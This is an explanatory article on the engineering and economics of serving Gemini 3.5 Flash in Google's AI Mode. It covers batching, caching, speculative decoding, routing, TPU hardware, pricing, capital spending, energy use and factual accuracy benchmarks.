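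During prefill, all the input tokens are already available, so the chip can fetch a block of parameters from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens. During decode, the model can't start on a token until it has chosen the one before, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token, which leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. In *Looking back at speculative decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024) estimate that AI chips can do hundreds of operations for every byte they read from memory, whereas a transformer usually does only a few per byte during decode.

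At 280 tokens a second, each token must be generated in about 3.6 milliseconds. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, can read 7.4 terabytes per second from its memory. In 3.6 milliseconds it reads about 26 gigabytes, or 14% of the 192 gigabytes its memory holds. If the made-up model took one byte per parameter and had to read all 220 gigabytes for each token, it would need at least nine of these chips working in parallel.

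Those chips have to exchange results in every layer, within the same 3.6 milliseconds. The messages are small and frequent, so the delay before each one arrives matters more than how much data the links can carry. Ma and Patterson note that a mixture of experts makes this harder because it needs more memory and communication.

Faster chips alone don't solve the problem, because arithmetic has improved faster than memory. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of Nvidia's chips at one kind of arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The fast memory that AI chips use also became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025.

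### What has Google confirmed?

Google has described many ways to serve models efficiently, but has confirmed using only a few of them in Search. Its fullest account, by Elsworth and colleagues, covers the Gemini app, which may use different machines and settings from Search.

| Technique | What it does | Confirmed for Search? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | Writes many answers at once | No | Google describes it for Gemini models; standard practice |
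| Key-value cache | Keeps results for earlier text | No | Google sized a chip's memory for it; standard practice |
| Reuse of shared prefixes | Skips text already processed for another request | No | Developers pay less for reused input |
| Speculative decoding | Produces several tokens per step | Yes, for AI Overviews | Google also uses it for 3.5 Flash |
| Separate machines for reading and writing | Stops long inputs from delaying other answers | No | Google lists it as a way to serve models; common practice |
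| Lower-precision numbers | Reduces the bytes to read | No | Google describes it for Gemini models |
| Distillation | Makes a smaller model perform better | Indirectly: AI Mode ran a Flash model | Google says it distils its Flash models |
| Routing | Sends easier questions to faster models | Yes, for AI Mode and AI Overviews | – |

### Batching

Batching lets the chips serve many people each time they read the model's parameters. At each step, the chips read the parameters, apply them to the latest token of every answer in the batch, and generate one new token for each. In modern systems, a new question can usually join the batch as soon as another answer finishes, so a short answer doesn't have to wait for a long one.

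Decode needs batching much more than prefill does. According to *InfiniLoRA (2026)*, a paper on serving customised models, a single request can keep a prefill chip busy, while a decode chip needs tens to hundreds of requests to make full use of its memory bandwidth.

Users in a batch share the parameters, but each has a separate key-value cache, which stores the model's results for that user's text. Suppose this cache takes 50 kilobytes per token (another made-up number). The example question's 22,000 tokens then need 1.1 gigabytes, which the chips must read at every step along with the parameters. The table shows how many Ironwood chips the made-up model would need to write 83,000 answers at 280 tokens a second each.

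| Answers per batch | Parameters read per step | Caches read per step | Chips per copy of the model | Copies | Total chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 GB | 1 GB | 2 | 83,000 | 166,000 |
| 10 | 100 GB | 11 GB | 5 | 8,300 | 41,500 |
| 100 | 219 GB | 110 GB | 13 | 830 | 10,800 |
| 1,000 | 220 GB | 1,100 GB | 50 | 83 | 4,150 |

A single token uses only 5 of the 100 experts, but 100 tokens together use almost all of them, assuming they choose evenly and independently. This is why the second column grows at first and then stops. Serving answers in batches of 100 takes about a fifteenth as many chips as serving them one at a time. Going from 100 to 1,000 saves much less, because by then the chips spend most of their time reading caches.

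These are minimum numbers for an invented model. They leave out prefill, spare machines and the time chips spend communicating, and synchronizing 50 chips at this speed would be hard. They also don't include speculative decoding, which would lower the totals.

A larger batch makes each step longer unless the operator adds chips, so a service can trade speed for lower cost. Google said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that the cost of inference rises quickly as response times fall, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A search engine can't wait long to fill a batch, but its batches fill quickly because thousands of questions arrive every second.

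### The key-value cache and shared prefixes

For attention, every layer calculates two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. The model calculates these once and stores them in a cache, because it would otherwise have to recalculate them for up to 22,000 tokens each time it added one.

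At 1.1 gigabytes each, 83,000 answers in progress would need about 91 terabytes of memory, as much as 475 Ironwood chips hold. Thinking tokens also add to the cache.

Servers can also reuse a cache between requests that begin with the same text. In the example question, Google's instructions and tool descriptions take up the first 2,000 tokens. If they were the same for everyone, a server could process them once and start each question at token 2,001, saving a tenth of the prefill work. The shared text has to come first because every token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. If the user's location came before the instructions, a server could share almost nothing between a user in Manchester and one in Leeds. For the same reason, two users whose questions bring up the same web page usually can't share the cache for that page.

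The savings are larger in a conversation. A follow-up to the example question might contain 20,500 tokens of earlier text and 18,000 tokens of new text. If the server reused the cache for the earlier text, the model would have to process only the new text, which is less than half of the total. But the server would have to keep the cache while the user reads the answer. If Google kept every conversation's cache for five minutes, it would be storing about 3.5 million caches at a time, which would take up 3.5 million gigabytes. That is more than the memory of 18,000 Ironwood chips, so caches probably have to move to cheaper memory or expire early.

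Google gives developers a discount for this kind of reuse. The reseller Vercel's page *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite* lists $0.03 per million tokens for cached input and $0.30 for ordinary input. Prices don't have to match costs, but the 90% discount suggests that reuse saves Google most of the work of processing the input.

Ma and Patterson suggest a new kind of memory that might help with search in particular. It would stack flash memory, the kind used in phones and solid-state drives, to hold about ten times as much as today's fast memory. Frequent writes wear flash out, so it is a poor place for a cache that changes with every token, but it could hold a model's parameters or billions of web documents for an AI search engine.

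### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle during decode. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model checks the whole draft in one step, much as it processes an input, and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. It also adds one token itself, so each step produces at least one token even if the whole draft is rejected.

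This works because some tokens are much easier to predict than others. Leviathan and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins by repeating a question about the square root of 7. A small model can copy the "7", but producing "2.646" may require the large one. AI Mode's answers often repeat names and prices from the question or the retrieved pages, so they should be fairly easy to draft.

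The large model doesn't simply accept any token that looks plausible. It accepts a drafted token with this probability:

probability of acceptance = the smaller of 1 and (large model's probability ÷ small model's probability)

A toy example from *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding*, by Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues (2024), shows why this leaves the output unchanged. The example has only two possible tokens, A and B. The large model gives A a probability of 1/3 and B 2/3, while the small model gives A 2/3 and B 1/3. When the small model drafts B, the large model always accepts it. When the small model drafts A, the large model accepts it half the time and otherwise replaces it with B. The final token is therefore A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, the same as if the large model had generated it alone.

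The speedup depends on how often the large model accepts the drafts. If it accepts each token with a probability of 80%, a draft of four tokens gives on average

(1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 3.4 tokens per step

At 280 tokens a second, each step can then last 12 milliseconds instead of 3.6, and an Ironwood chip can read about 89 gigabytes in that time instead of 26. The time taken by the small model reduces this gain.

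Published results are mostly in the same range. The original method used a draft model with 60 million parameters to make a translation model with 11 billion about three times as fast. Google Cloud's *From research to production* reports that EAGLE-3 makes decoding two to three times as fast for open models. Instead of using a separate draft model, EAGLE-3 adds a drafting component 2–5% of the main model's size. Apple's *Mirror Speculative Decoding* reports speedups of 2.8 to 5.8 times on models of 14 to 66 billion parameters.

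The draft model takes up memory, and the large model wastes arithmetic on the tokens it rejects. *Speculative cascades*, by Narasimhan and Menon (2025), gives an example in which both models would correctly answer a question about the astronaut Buzz Aldrin, but the small one would begin with "Buzz" and the large one with "Edwin". The large model would therefore reject the whole draft. Speculative decoding probably also helps less with very large batches, which leave fewer arithmetic units idle.

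Google confirmed in December 2024 that it used speculative decoding in AI Overviews, and called it a significant part of the optimisations there. Matias (2026), who heads Google Research, wrote in *A New Era of Discovery* that two refinements of the technique "enabled the current speed of Gemini 3.5 Flash" on Google's TPUs. The post doesn't link this to AI Mode, but Google probably uses the technique there too.

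One refinement is block verification, which judges the drafted tokens together instead of one by one. In the toy example, it raises the average number of accepted tokens in a two-token draft from 1.11 to 1.22. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Google's older PaLM 2 models, it made generation 5–8% faster than the usual token-by-token check, without changing the output distribution. The other refinement is tree-structured drafting, in which the small model proposes several possible continuations at once. If the large model rejects one branch early, it may still accept another. Matias gives no figure for how much either refinement contributed to the speed of 3.5 Flash.

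### Separate machines for reading and writing

When the same chips handle both phases, a new question can interrupt the answers already in progress. Reading the example question takes about 0.2 seconds, enough time to add 56 tokens to each of the other answers. Users reading those answers would see the text stop and start.

Many services therefore read questions on one group of machines and write answers on another. The first group builds the key-value cache and sends it over the network to the second. Each group can then use batch sizes and chips that suit its work. *LLMs in Cloud (2026)*, a survey of serving methods, cites a 2024 system that achieved, in the best case, ten times the "goodput" this way. Goodput means the amount of work a system completes within its time limits, so it can increase much more than raw speed does.

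In the example, one group has to send the other about a gigabyte of cache for each question. At a billion questions a day, that would be 11.6 terabytes every second, which is a heavy load on a data centre's network.

The operator also has to keep the two groups in balance. According to *When Does Disaggregation Pay? (2026)*, caches pile up if prefill gets ahead, and the decode machines sit idle if it falls behind. The right balance depends on the questions. For a Deep Search report, the model processes far more text for each word it generates than in a short conversation, so a change in what people ask could overload one group and leave the other with too little work.

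A simpler option is to cut long inputs into pieces and process them one at a time between decode steps. This avoids moving the cache, but the two phases still share the same chips. Google hasn't said which method Search uses. Elsworth and colleagues include running the phases on separate machines in a list of approaches to efficient serving, and say Google has developed or used many of these approaches at scale. Ma and Patterson say the two phases often run on different servers.

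### Lower-precision numbers

A parameter takes two bytes when stored in 16 bits, one byte in 8 bits, and half a byte in 4 bits. The made-up model would need 440, 220 or 110 gigabytes, so halving the precision also halves the time it takes to read the parameters.

Storing parameters in four bits loses accuracy, because four bits can represent only 16 different values and the system has to round each parameter to one of them. In a simple scheme with values 0.05 apart, it would store 0.137 as 0.15. Using a separate scale for each small group of parameters keeps the gaps between values small where the parameters are small. Training can also include the rounding, so the model learns to work with it.

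In the batching table, going from 8 to 4 bits would reduce the chips per copy from 13 to 9 for batches of 100. The chip count wouldn't halve because the caches would stay the same size unless the operator stored them at lower precision too. Elsworth and colleagues say that Google uses narrower number formats for Gemini models without reducing answer quality. Google hasn't published the precision of 3.5 Flash, and the paper includes no test results showing how much a given format reduces quality.

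### Smaller models for easier questions

Distillation saves work in every phase, because a smaller model does less arithmetic and has fewer parameters to read. Elsworth and colleagues point out that a smaller model also lets Google use larger batches and still answer within the same time. But Google has to train the larger model first, and a small model can store fewer facts, though AI Mode can look many of them up.

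Google can save more by using different models for different questions. In November 2025, it began sending the hardest AI Mode questions from paying subscribers to Gemini 3 Pro, while faster models handled simpler ones. Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, called this "intelligent automatic model routing", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025). Google extended this routing to AI Overviews in January 2026, again for subscribers and in English, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026).

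Search gained a cheaper option in July, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) quotes a reply in which Rajan Patel of Google said that Search would send the model some queries, depending on what the user asked. Patel said it was especially good at understanding what users meant in conversational questions.

Flash-Lite writes about 350 tokens a second, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. Its default thinking level for developers is minimal. If half of the billion daily questions went to Flash-Lite and it wrote 500 tokens for each without thinking, the number of answers in progress would fall from 83,000 to about 50,000. Most of this saving would come from skipping the thinking tokens rather than from the higher speed. Each Flash-Lite answer would also need less hardware if the model is smaller, as its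 price suggests.

If the router chooses the wrong model, the answer can be worse. How much worse depends on the task: Flash-Lite nearly matched 3.5 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro (54.2% against 55.1%) but scored far lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (54% against 76.2%). The router has to classify the task from the question alone, and a short question can involve a lot of work. Answering "Cheapest week in Kraków?" takes several searches and some arithmetic.

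An alternative is a cascade, in which the small model answers first and the system passes the question to the large model if the small one isn't confident. The decision can then draw on more than the question's wording. But Narasimhan and Menon note that when a question is passed on, the user's wait for the small model has been wasted and the large model has to start again from the beginning. They propose a hybrid in which the large model checks the small one's draft, as in speculative decoding, but may accept wording that differs from what it would have produced. In their tests on summarising, mathematics and other tasks, the hybrid often gave a better balance of speed and quality than either method alone. Google hasn't said that Search uses it, and Patel's description fits a router that chooses a model before any model answers.

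### TPU 8i, Google's chip for inference

Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs shortly before I/O 2026: TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i mainly for inference. Earlier generations did both jobs, at least in part. The table combines specifications from Tom's Hardware and StorageReview with the figures for Ironwood.

| | TPU 8i | TPU 8t | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Inference | Training | Both |
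| Main memory | 288 GB | 216 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8,601 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 7,400 GB/s |
| Memory on the chip itself | 384 MB | 128 MB | 128 MB |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 10,100 trillion | 12,600 trillion | – |
| Chips in one linked group, at most | 1,152 | 9,600 | 9,216 |

TPU 8i does less arithmetic per second than the training chip but has more memory bandwidth, which suits decode. It can read about 31 gigabytes in 3.6 milliseconds, compared with Ironwood's 26. The improvement is only 16%, so memory is still a limit.

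Google made larger changes to the way the chips communicate. Earlier TPUs are connected in a three-dimensional grid, where a message may pass through many chips. TPU 8i uses a layout called Boardfly, in which four chips form a board, eight boards form a group, and up to 36 groups connect to each other (4 × 8 × 36 = 1,152 chips). A message needs at most 7 hops instead of 16, according to ServeTheHome. This should particularly help a mixture-of-experts model, because a token's experts may be on different chips in every layer. Google also doubled the bandwidth of the links and added a unit near the network connection that combines results from several chips, so the data doesn't have to travel through the main part of the chip and its memory.

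In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says that Google sized the on-chip memory for the key-value caches of reasoning models, and that this memory keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". That can hardly include every cache in a large batch. In the made-up example, one question's cache takes 1.1 gigabytes, which would barely fit in the on-chip memory of three chips, and 13 chips could hold only four of the batch's 100 caches. The claim is more plausible for shorter texts, more compact caches or models spread over many more chips.

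Vahdat also says that TPU 8i delivers 80% better performance per dollar than Ironwood. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives this figure for fast inference with large mixture-of-experts models, the kind of work that gains most from the new network. If the figure holds, Google could serve almost twice as many users for the same money, but it hasn't published the test behind it.

AI Mode probably didn't depend on TPU 8i when 3.5 Flash became its default model. Google had announced that the chip would become generally available later in 2026, and in mid-November its page for cloud customers still listed the chip as "coming soon", while Ironwood was already on offer. Google can use its own chips before it rents them out, and the fast version of 3.5 Flash in Antigravity ran on new TPUs. But a service with a billion monthly users needs many chips, and most of those Google had in May were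 Ironwood or older. Google Cloud confirms that Search runs on TPUs but doesn't say which generation.

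## What does it cost in money and energy?

Answering the example question with Gemini 3.5 Flash cost a developer about 4.8 cents at Google's list price, three times as much as with Gemini 3 Flash. AI Mode users paid nothing. Google's own cost was probably well below the list price, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that the cost of an AI Mode answer was falling. Electricity makes up very little of Google's cost.

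### A more expensive model, given away

Google charges developers one price for each token the model reads and a higher price for each token it writes, including thinking tokens. The table uses the list prices Willison compared on release day. The Flash-Lite prices follow from Willison's remark that 3.5 Flash cost six times as much.

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | The example question |
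|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9.00 | 4.8 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | 1.6 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | 6.4 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | 0.8 cents |

For 3.5 Flash, the calculation is:

- reading: 20,000 × $1.50 ÷ 1 million = 3.0 cents
- writing: 2,000 × $9.00 ÷ 1 million = 1.8 cents

The new Flash model was much closer in price to Google's Pro model than to the old Flash. Willison found it interesting that Google would put the model into so many free products after raising its price so much, and suspected that the big AI companies were starting to test how much developers would pay. OpenAI had doubled its price per token between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.46 times as much as the version before it, because it split the same text into more tokens. The Decoder put the real increases lower, at 50–90% for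 GPT-5.5, which needed fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, and 30–40% for Opus 4.7.

If Willison was right, the increase says little about Google's own costs, and giving the model away is less puzzling than it looks.

The cost of a question also varies a lot with what the model has to do:

| Assumption | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example question | 3.0 cents | 1.8 cents | 4.8 cents |
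| No thinking tokens | 3.0 | 0.45 | 3.45 |
| 5,000 tokens read instead of 20,000 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 2.55 |
| 50,000 tokens read | 7.5 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| First 2,000 tokens already in the cache | 2.73 | 1.8 | 4.53 |
| A generated page with 10,000 tokens of code added | 3.0 | 10.8 | 13.8 |

The last row shows why generated interfaces are expensive. Willison tests many models by having them write the code for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. The request was only 11 tokens long, but Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 14,403 tokens, which cost just under 13 cents.

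### What a full set of tests costs

A price per token doesn't show how many tokens a model needs to finish a job. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes what it costs to run its whole Intelligence Index on each model. These are the May 2026 figures, as Willison listed them:

| Model and setting | Cost of running the index | Cost of 3.5 Flash relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | $1,552 | – |
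| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | $278 | 5.6 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $892 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, medium | $1,199 | 1.3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without reasoning | $1,217 | 1.3 times |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | $3,357 | 0.46 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest setting | $5,117 | 0.30 times |

The price per token had tripled, but the cost of the index rose more than fivefold. According to Artificial Analysis, the model wrote about as much as its predecessor, 73 million tokens against 72 million, but read far more. The published totals are enough for a rough breakdown of the increase:

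| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost with Gemini 3 Flash | $278 |
| Added by tripling the prices | $557 |
| Added by 1 million more tokens written, at $9 | $9 |
| Added by more tokens read (the remainder) | $708 |
| **Cost with Gemini 3.5 Flash** | **$1,552** |

The extra input added more to the bill than the price increase did. It came from the agent tests, where 3.5 Flash took more turns. An agent normally reprocesses the whole history of its task at every turn, so its total input grows much faster than the number of turns.

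Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the model processes the whole history every turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 23 turns on GDPval-AA, so it would process 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 23) = 276,000 tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash averages 49 turns, so it would process 1,225,000 tokens, about 4.4 times as many in roughly twice the turns.

Caching reduces the difference without removing it. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* lists Google's price for text it has already processed as $0.15 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price. If all the repeated text in this example qualified, reading would cost about 25 cents for the 49-turn task and 7 cents for the 23-turn one.

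An ordinary AI Mode question needs only a few turns, so the threefold price increase is a better guide to its cost than the fivefold increase on the index. The information agents Google added to Search work more like the agents in the tests, and their costs could grow in the same way if each run included the history of earlier runs.

### Is it "less than half the price" of its competitors?

In the conference's opening speech, Pichai said that Flash delivered frontier-level capabilities "at less than half the price of comparable frontier models". Google was more careful in its list of announcements, saying the model could help complete long tasks "often at less than half the cost of other frontier models".

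Both claims hold on the Intelligence Index if the competitors are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at their highest settings. Google probably meant these models, since the chart in Pichai's speech showed them at those settings. But 3.5 Flash cost more than either competitor at the lower settings in the table. Those cheaper runs probably scored lower, so Google could reasonably argue they weren't comparable.

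Like the fourfold speed claim, this claim doesn't hold when 3.5 Flash is compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. 3.5 Flash cost 25% less per token than 3.1 Pro, but 74% more to run on the index.

Pichai also said that a company processing a trillion tokens a day would save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of them from other frontier models to 3.5 Flash. The company would be moving 292 trillion tokens a year, so the saving would have to average at least $3.42 per million tokens. Switching from 3.1 Pro saves only $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, which isn't enough. The example works only if the company switches from models more expensive than 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash doesn't use many more tokens than they do.

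*Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* concluded that the name Flash no longer implied a clear cost advantage for developers who run agents. That is fair for someone choosing between Google's own models, but a company that had been running Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting could still have saved a lot of money by switching.

### Why the list price isn't Google's cost

If AI Mode answered the example question a billion times a day, it would cost $48 million a day at list price, or about $17.5 billion a year. At 75 million times a day, it would cost $1.3 billion a year. Google pays less than these amounts for several reasons.

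The list price includes a profit margin. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) reports a first-quarter operating margin of 32.9% for Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI models to other companies. At that margin, the example question's list price of 4.8 cents would include about 3.2 cents of cost. This is only an illustration, because Google Cloud also sells storage, office software and security services, and its margin on a Flash model may be higher or lower.

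Google also designs its own chips, so it doesn't pay another chip designer's profit on them. It can reuse cached text, fill large batches with questions from all over the world and send easy questions to Flash-Lite. The price developers pay also has to cover sales, support and customers whose requests arrive unevenly.

The list price is closer to Google's true cost if you count the revenue it loses by using chips for free answers. In April 2026, Pichai told investors that Google was short of computing power and that its Cloud revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand. While chips are scarce, each free answer in AI Mode uses capacity that Google could have rented to a paying customer, and the lost revenue may be much more than the cost of electricity and hardware.

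### What Alphabet said about the cost of an answer

On the same call, Pichai said that Google had reduced the cost of "core AI responses" in Search by more than 30% since upgrading AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3, and credited improvements in hardware and engineering. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had reduced the cost of AI Mode responses that quarter "to its lowest level since launch", even though it had added more advanced AI capabilities.

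Google made 3.5 Flash the default that quarter. If the new model had cost three times as much to run as the old one, Google would have needed very large savings elsewhere to reach a record low. The statement is therefore fairly good evidence that the price for developers rose much more than Google's own cost.

The record low isn't conclusive, because Alphabet gave no amount in cents and didn't explain how it calculated the cost. The quarter ran from April to June, and 3.5 Flash was the default for only the last six weeks, so the low point could have come before the switch. Google could also have lowered the cost of an answer by having the model do less reasoning or process fewer passages, without making the model itself cheaper. The 3.5 version of Flash-Lite can't explain the record, because Google didn't release it until July.

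### Does AI Mode pay for itself?

Google earns most of its Search revenue from ads, and in 2026 it was still working out how to show them in AI Mode. In April, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, described a pilot called Direct Offers, which companies such as Gap and L'Oréal had signed up to test. Google was also testing an ad format that shows shops selling the products AI Mode recommends. Some shoppers could buy from the cosmetics chain Ulta Beauty without leaving AI Mode.

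By October, investors had become more worried about AI Mode's income than its cost. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that Schindler named AI Mode's lower earnings as one reason Search revenue growth had slowed. Growth was 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Schindler also blamed exchange rates and changes in advertisers' spending, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Google didn't say how much less an AI Mode question earned than an ordinary search.

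Schindler's defence was that most AI Mode questions are additional. Any advertising income from a question that someone would never have typed into ordinary search is new, but if the question replaces an ordinary search, Google loses the difference in advertising income. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives his view some support, since Pichai said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. But additional questions help only if they earn more than they cost to answer.

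People also ask many of the questions while they are still comparing options before a purchase. The parent asking about Lisbon, Kraków and Athens may book a flight weeks later. An advertiser might pay well to reach that family, but would find it harder to tell whether the ad had worked.

On the April call, a JP Morgan analyst said Google had historically shown ads on about 20% of searches. If AI Mode did the same, each question with ads would have to bring in roughly 24 cents to cover a cost of 4.8 cents per question. At an assumed cost of 1 cent per question, roughly 5 cents would be enough. Schindler expected the share of searches with ads to rise, because Gemini understands long questions better and can match ads to them.

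Google can afford to run the model in AI Mode. Xinhua reports Search revenue of $63.35 billion for the third quarter, or about $253 billion a year at that rate. Even a billion questions a day at the full list price would cost only about 7% of that.

### Capital spending

The larger sums go into building the capacity. Pichai said in May 2026 that Google expected to spend about $180–190 billion on capital expenditure that year, roughly six times the $31 billion it spent in 2022. By October, Alphabet had raised the forecast to $195–205 billion and expected another significant increase in 2027, according to TechSpot.

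| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Increase over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $24.0 billion | 83% |
| October–December 2025 | $27.9 billion | 95% |
| January–March 2026 | $35.7 billion | 107% |
| April–June 2026 | $44.9 billion | 100% |
| July–September 2026 | $51.4 billion | 114% |

In the third quarter, Alphabet spent more on property and equipment than its businesses brought in as cash, for the second quarter in a row. It more than covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. To reach its forecast, it would have to spend another $63–73 billion in the last three months of the year. These figures come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

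AI Mode accounts for only part of this spending, and Alphabet doesn't publish how much. It also pays for training new models and for the computers that Google rents to other companies. By July, those customers had signed contracts worth $514 billion that Google had yet to fulfil. In the first quarter, about 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment.

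Alphabet's accounts also spread this spending over several years. If a server costs $60,000 and lasts six years (invented numbers), the accounts show a cost of $10,000 a year, called depreciation. Rijo reports depreciation of $8.4 billion for the third quarter, 49% more than a year earlier. Spending has risen quickly, and most of the cost of the 2026 servers will appear in later years.

The operating margin of Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, fell from 45.3% in the first quarter to about 41% in the third, when it earned $39.2 billion on revenue of $96.3 billion. Depreciation and the cost of AI answers may both have contributed, but so may slower growth in advertising.

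### How much electricity does an answer use?

Google's most detailed account of its AI's energy use is the August 2025 study by Elsworth and colleagues. They put the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours, about what a 10-watt light bulb uses in a minute and a half. Half of all text prompts used less than this and half used more.

The study counted 0.14 watt-hours for the AI chips and 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory in the same machines. Spare machines and data-centre overheads such as cooling each added 0.02. The study excluded model training, the user's device and the internet connection between that device and the data centre.

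At that rate, a billion questions a day would use

1 billion × 0.24 watt-hours = 240 megawatt-hours a day

or 10 megawatts on average (240 ÷ 24). Google has much larger amounts of power to manage. On a November 2026 investor call about energy, Alphabet (2026) said that its contracts with American utilities let it reduce its demand by a total of one gigawatt when the grid is under strain. That is a hundred times as much.

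The made-up mixture-of-experts model gives a similar result. It needed about 10,800 chips to write a billion answers a day in batches of 100. Assuming each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, the chips would use about 11 megawatts. The close match is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out reading the questions and keeping spare machines.

### Why AI Mode may use more, or less

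The median energy per prompt is a poor basis for estimating total energy use, because a few very long prompts can use much of the energy. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and a tenth uses 5, the median is 0.24 but the average is 0.72. A billion prompts a day at that average would need about 30 megawatts. Elsworth and colleagues published neither the average nor the length of the median prompt.

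An AI Mode question probably requires the model to process more text than a typical prompt in the app, and the searches and thinking tokens also use energy. If an AI Mode answer used ten times as much energy as the median app prompt, a billion answers a day would require an average of 100 megawatts.

Other changes since the study work in the opposite direction. The study found that the energy used per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, so a figure from 2025 may be a poor guide to 2026. On the November call, Alphabet said that its newest chips do up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood, and that its data centres use 83% less overhead energy than the industry average. It didn't give a new figure for energy per prompt.

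Electricity would be a small part of the cost even at the higher estimate. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 watt-hours costs 0.0024 cents, or one two-thousandth of the example question's list price. Ten times as much energy would cost 0.024 cents. Google's main expense is probably the chips and the buildings that house them, so keeping the chips busy saves it more money than cheaper electricity would.

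### Water

Elsworth and colleagues also estimated that the median prompt used 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. A billion prompts a day would use 260,000 litres, roughly a tenth of an Olympic swimming pool. This covers only the water used in data centres, mainly for cooling. Critics of the study thought Google should also have counted the water that power stations use.

A litre of water matters more at a data centre in a dry region than in a wet one, and an average for all of Google doesn't show this difference. Alphabet says it assesses the local water supply before it builds a data centre, and cools with air where water is scarce. Air cooling generally needs more electricity, so a data centre that saves water on site may use more energy for each answer.

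## Are its answers accurate?

No published test seems to measure how often AI Mode answered correctly while Gemini 3.5 Flash was its default model. Without search, the model gave fewer wrong answers than its predecessor but no more correct ones. The large studies of Google's AI answers tested AI Overviews, which had a different default model. In the best-known one, about 91% of answers to short factual questions were right, but the linked pages often didn't fully support them.

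Suppose the parent in Manchester asks AI Mode whether there is a direct flight to Kraków in October. The model might have learned the answer in training, AI Mode might answer correctly after searching, and the page it links to might mention the flight. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, the answer can be right while the link leads to a page about hotels, or the page can support the answer but be a year out of date.

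### What the model knows without searching

Artificial Analysis measures a model's own knowledge with a test called AA-Omniscience. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). One question asks which 2020 case from the Privy Council, a court in London, addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The model can't search, and it is told that declining to answer is better than giving a wrong answer.

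Another AI model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly correct. Two of the test's measures are:

- index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (all questions − correct)

Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 61% for Gemini 3.5 Flash at the high thinking level, down from 92% for Gemini 3 Flash. This doesn't mean that 61% of its answers were wrong, because the rate leaves out every question the model got right. The index, which *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* gives as 23, makes it possible to work out the actual shares. If *c* is the share of correct answers and *w* the share of wrong ones:

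1. The index gives c − w = 0.23.
2. The hallucination rate gives w = 0.61 × (1 − c).
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives 1.61c = 0.84, so c = 0.52.
4. Then w = 0.52 − 0.23 = 0.29.

The model therefore answered about 52% of the questions correctly and 29% wrongly. The other 19% are questions it declined or got partly right.

| Model | Index | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
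|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23 | 52% | 29% | 19% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 54% | 42% | 4% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |

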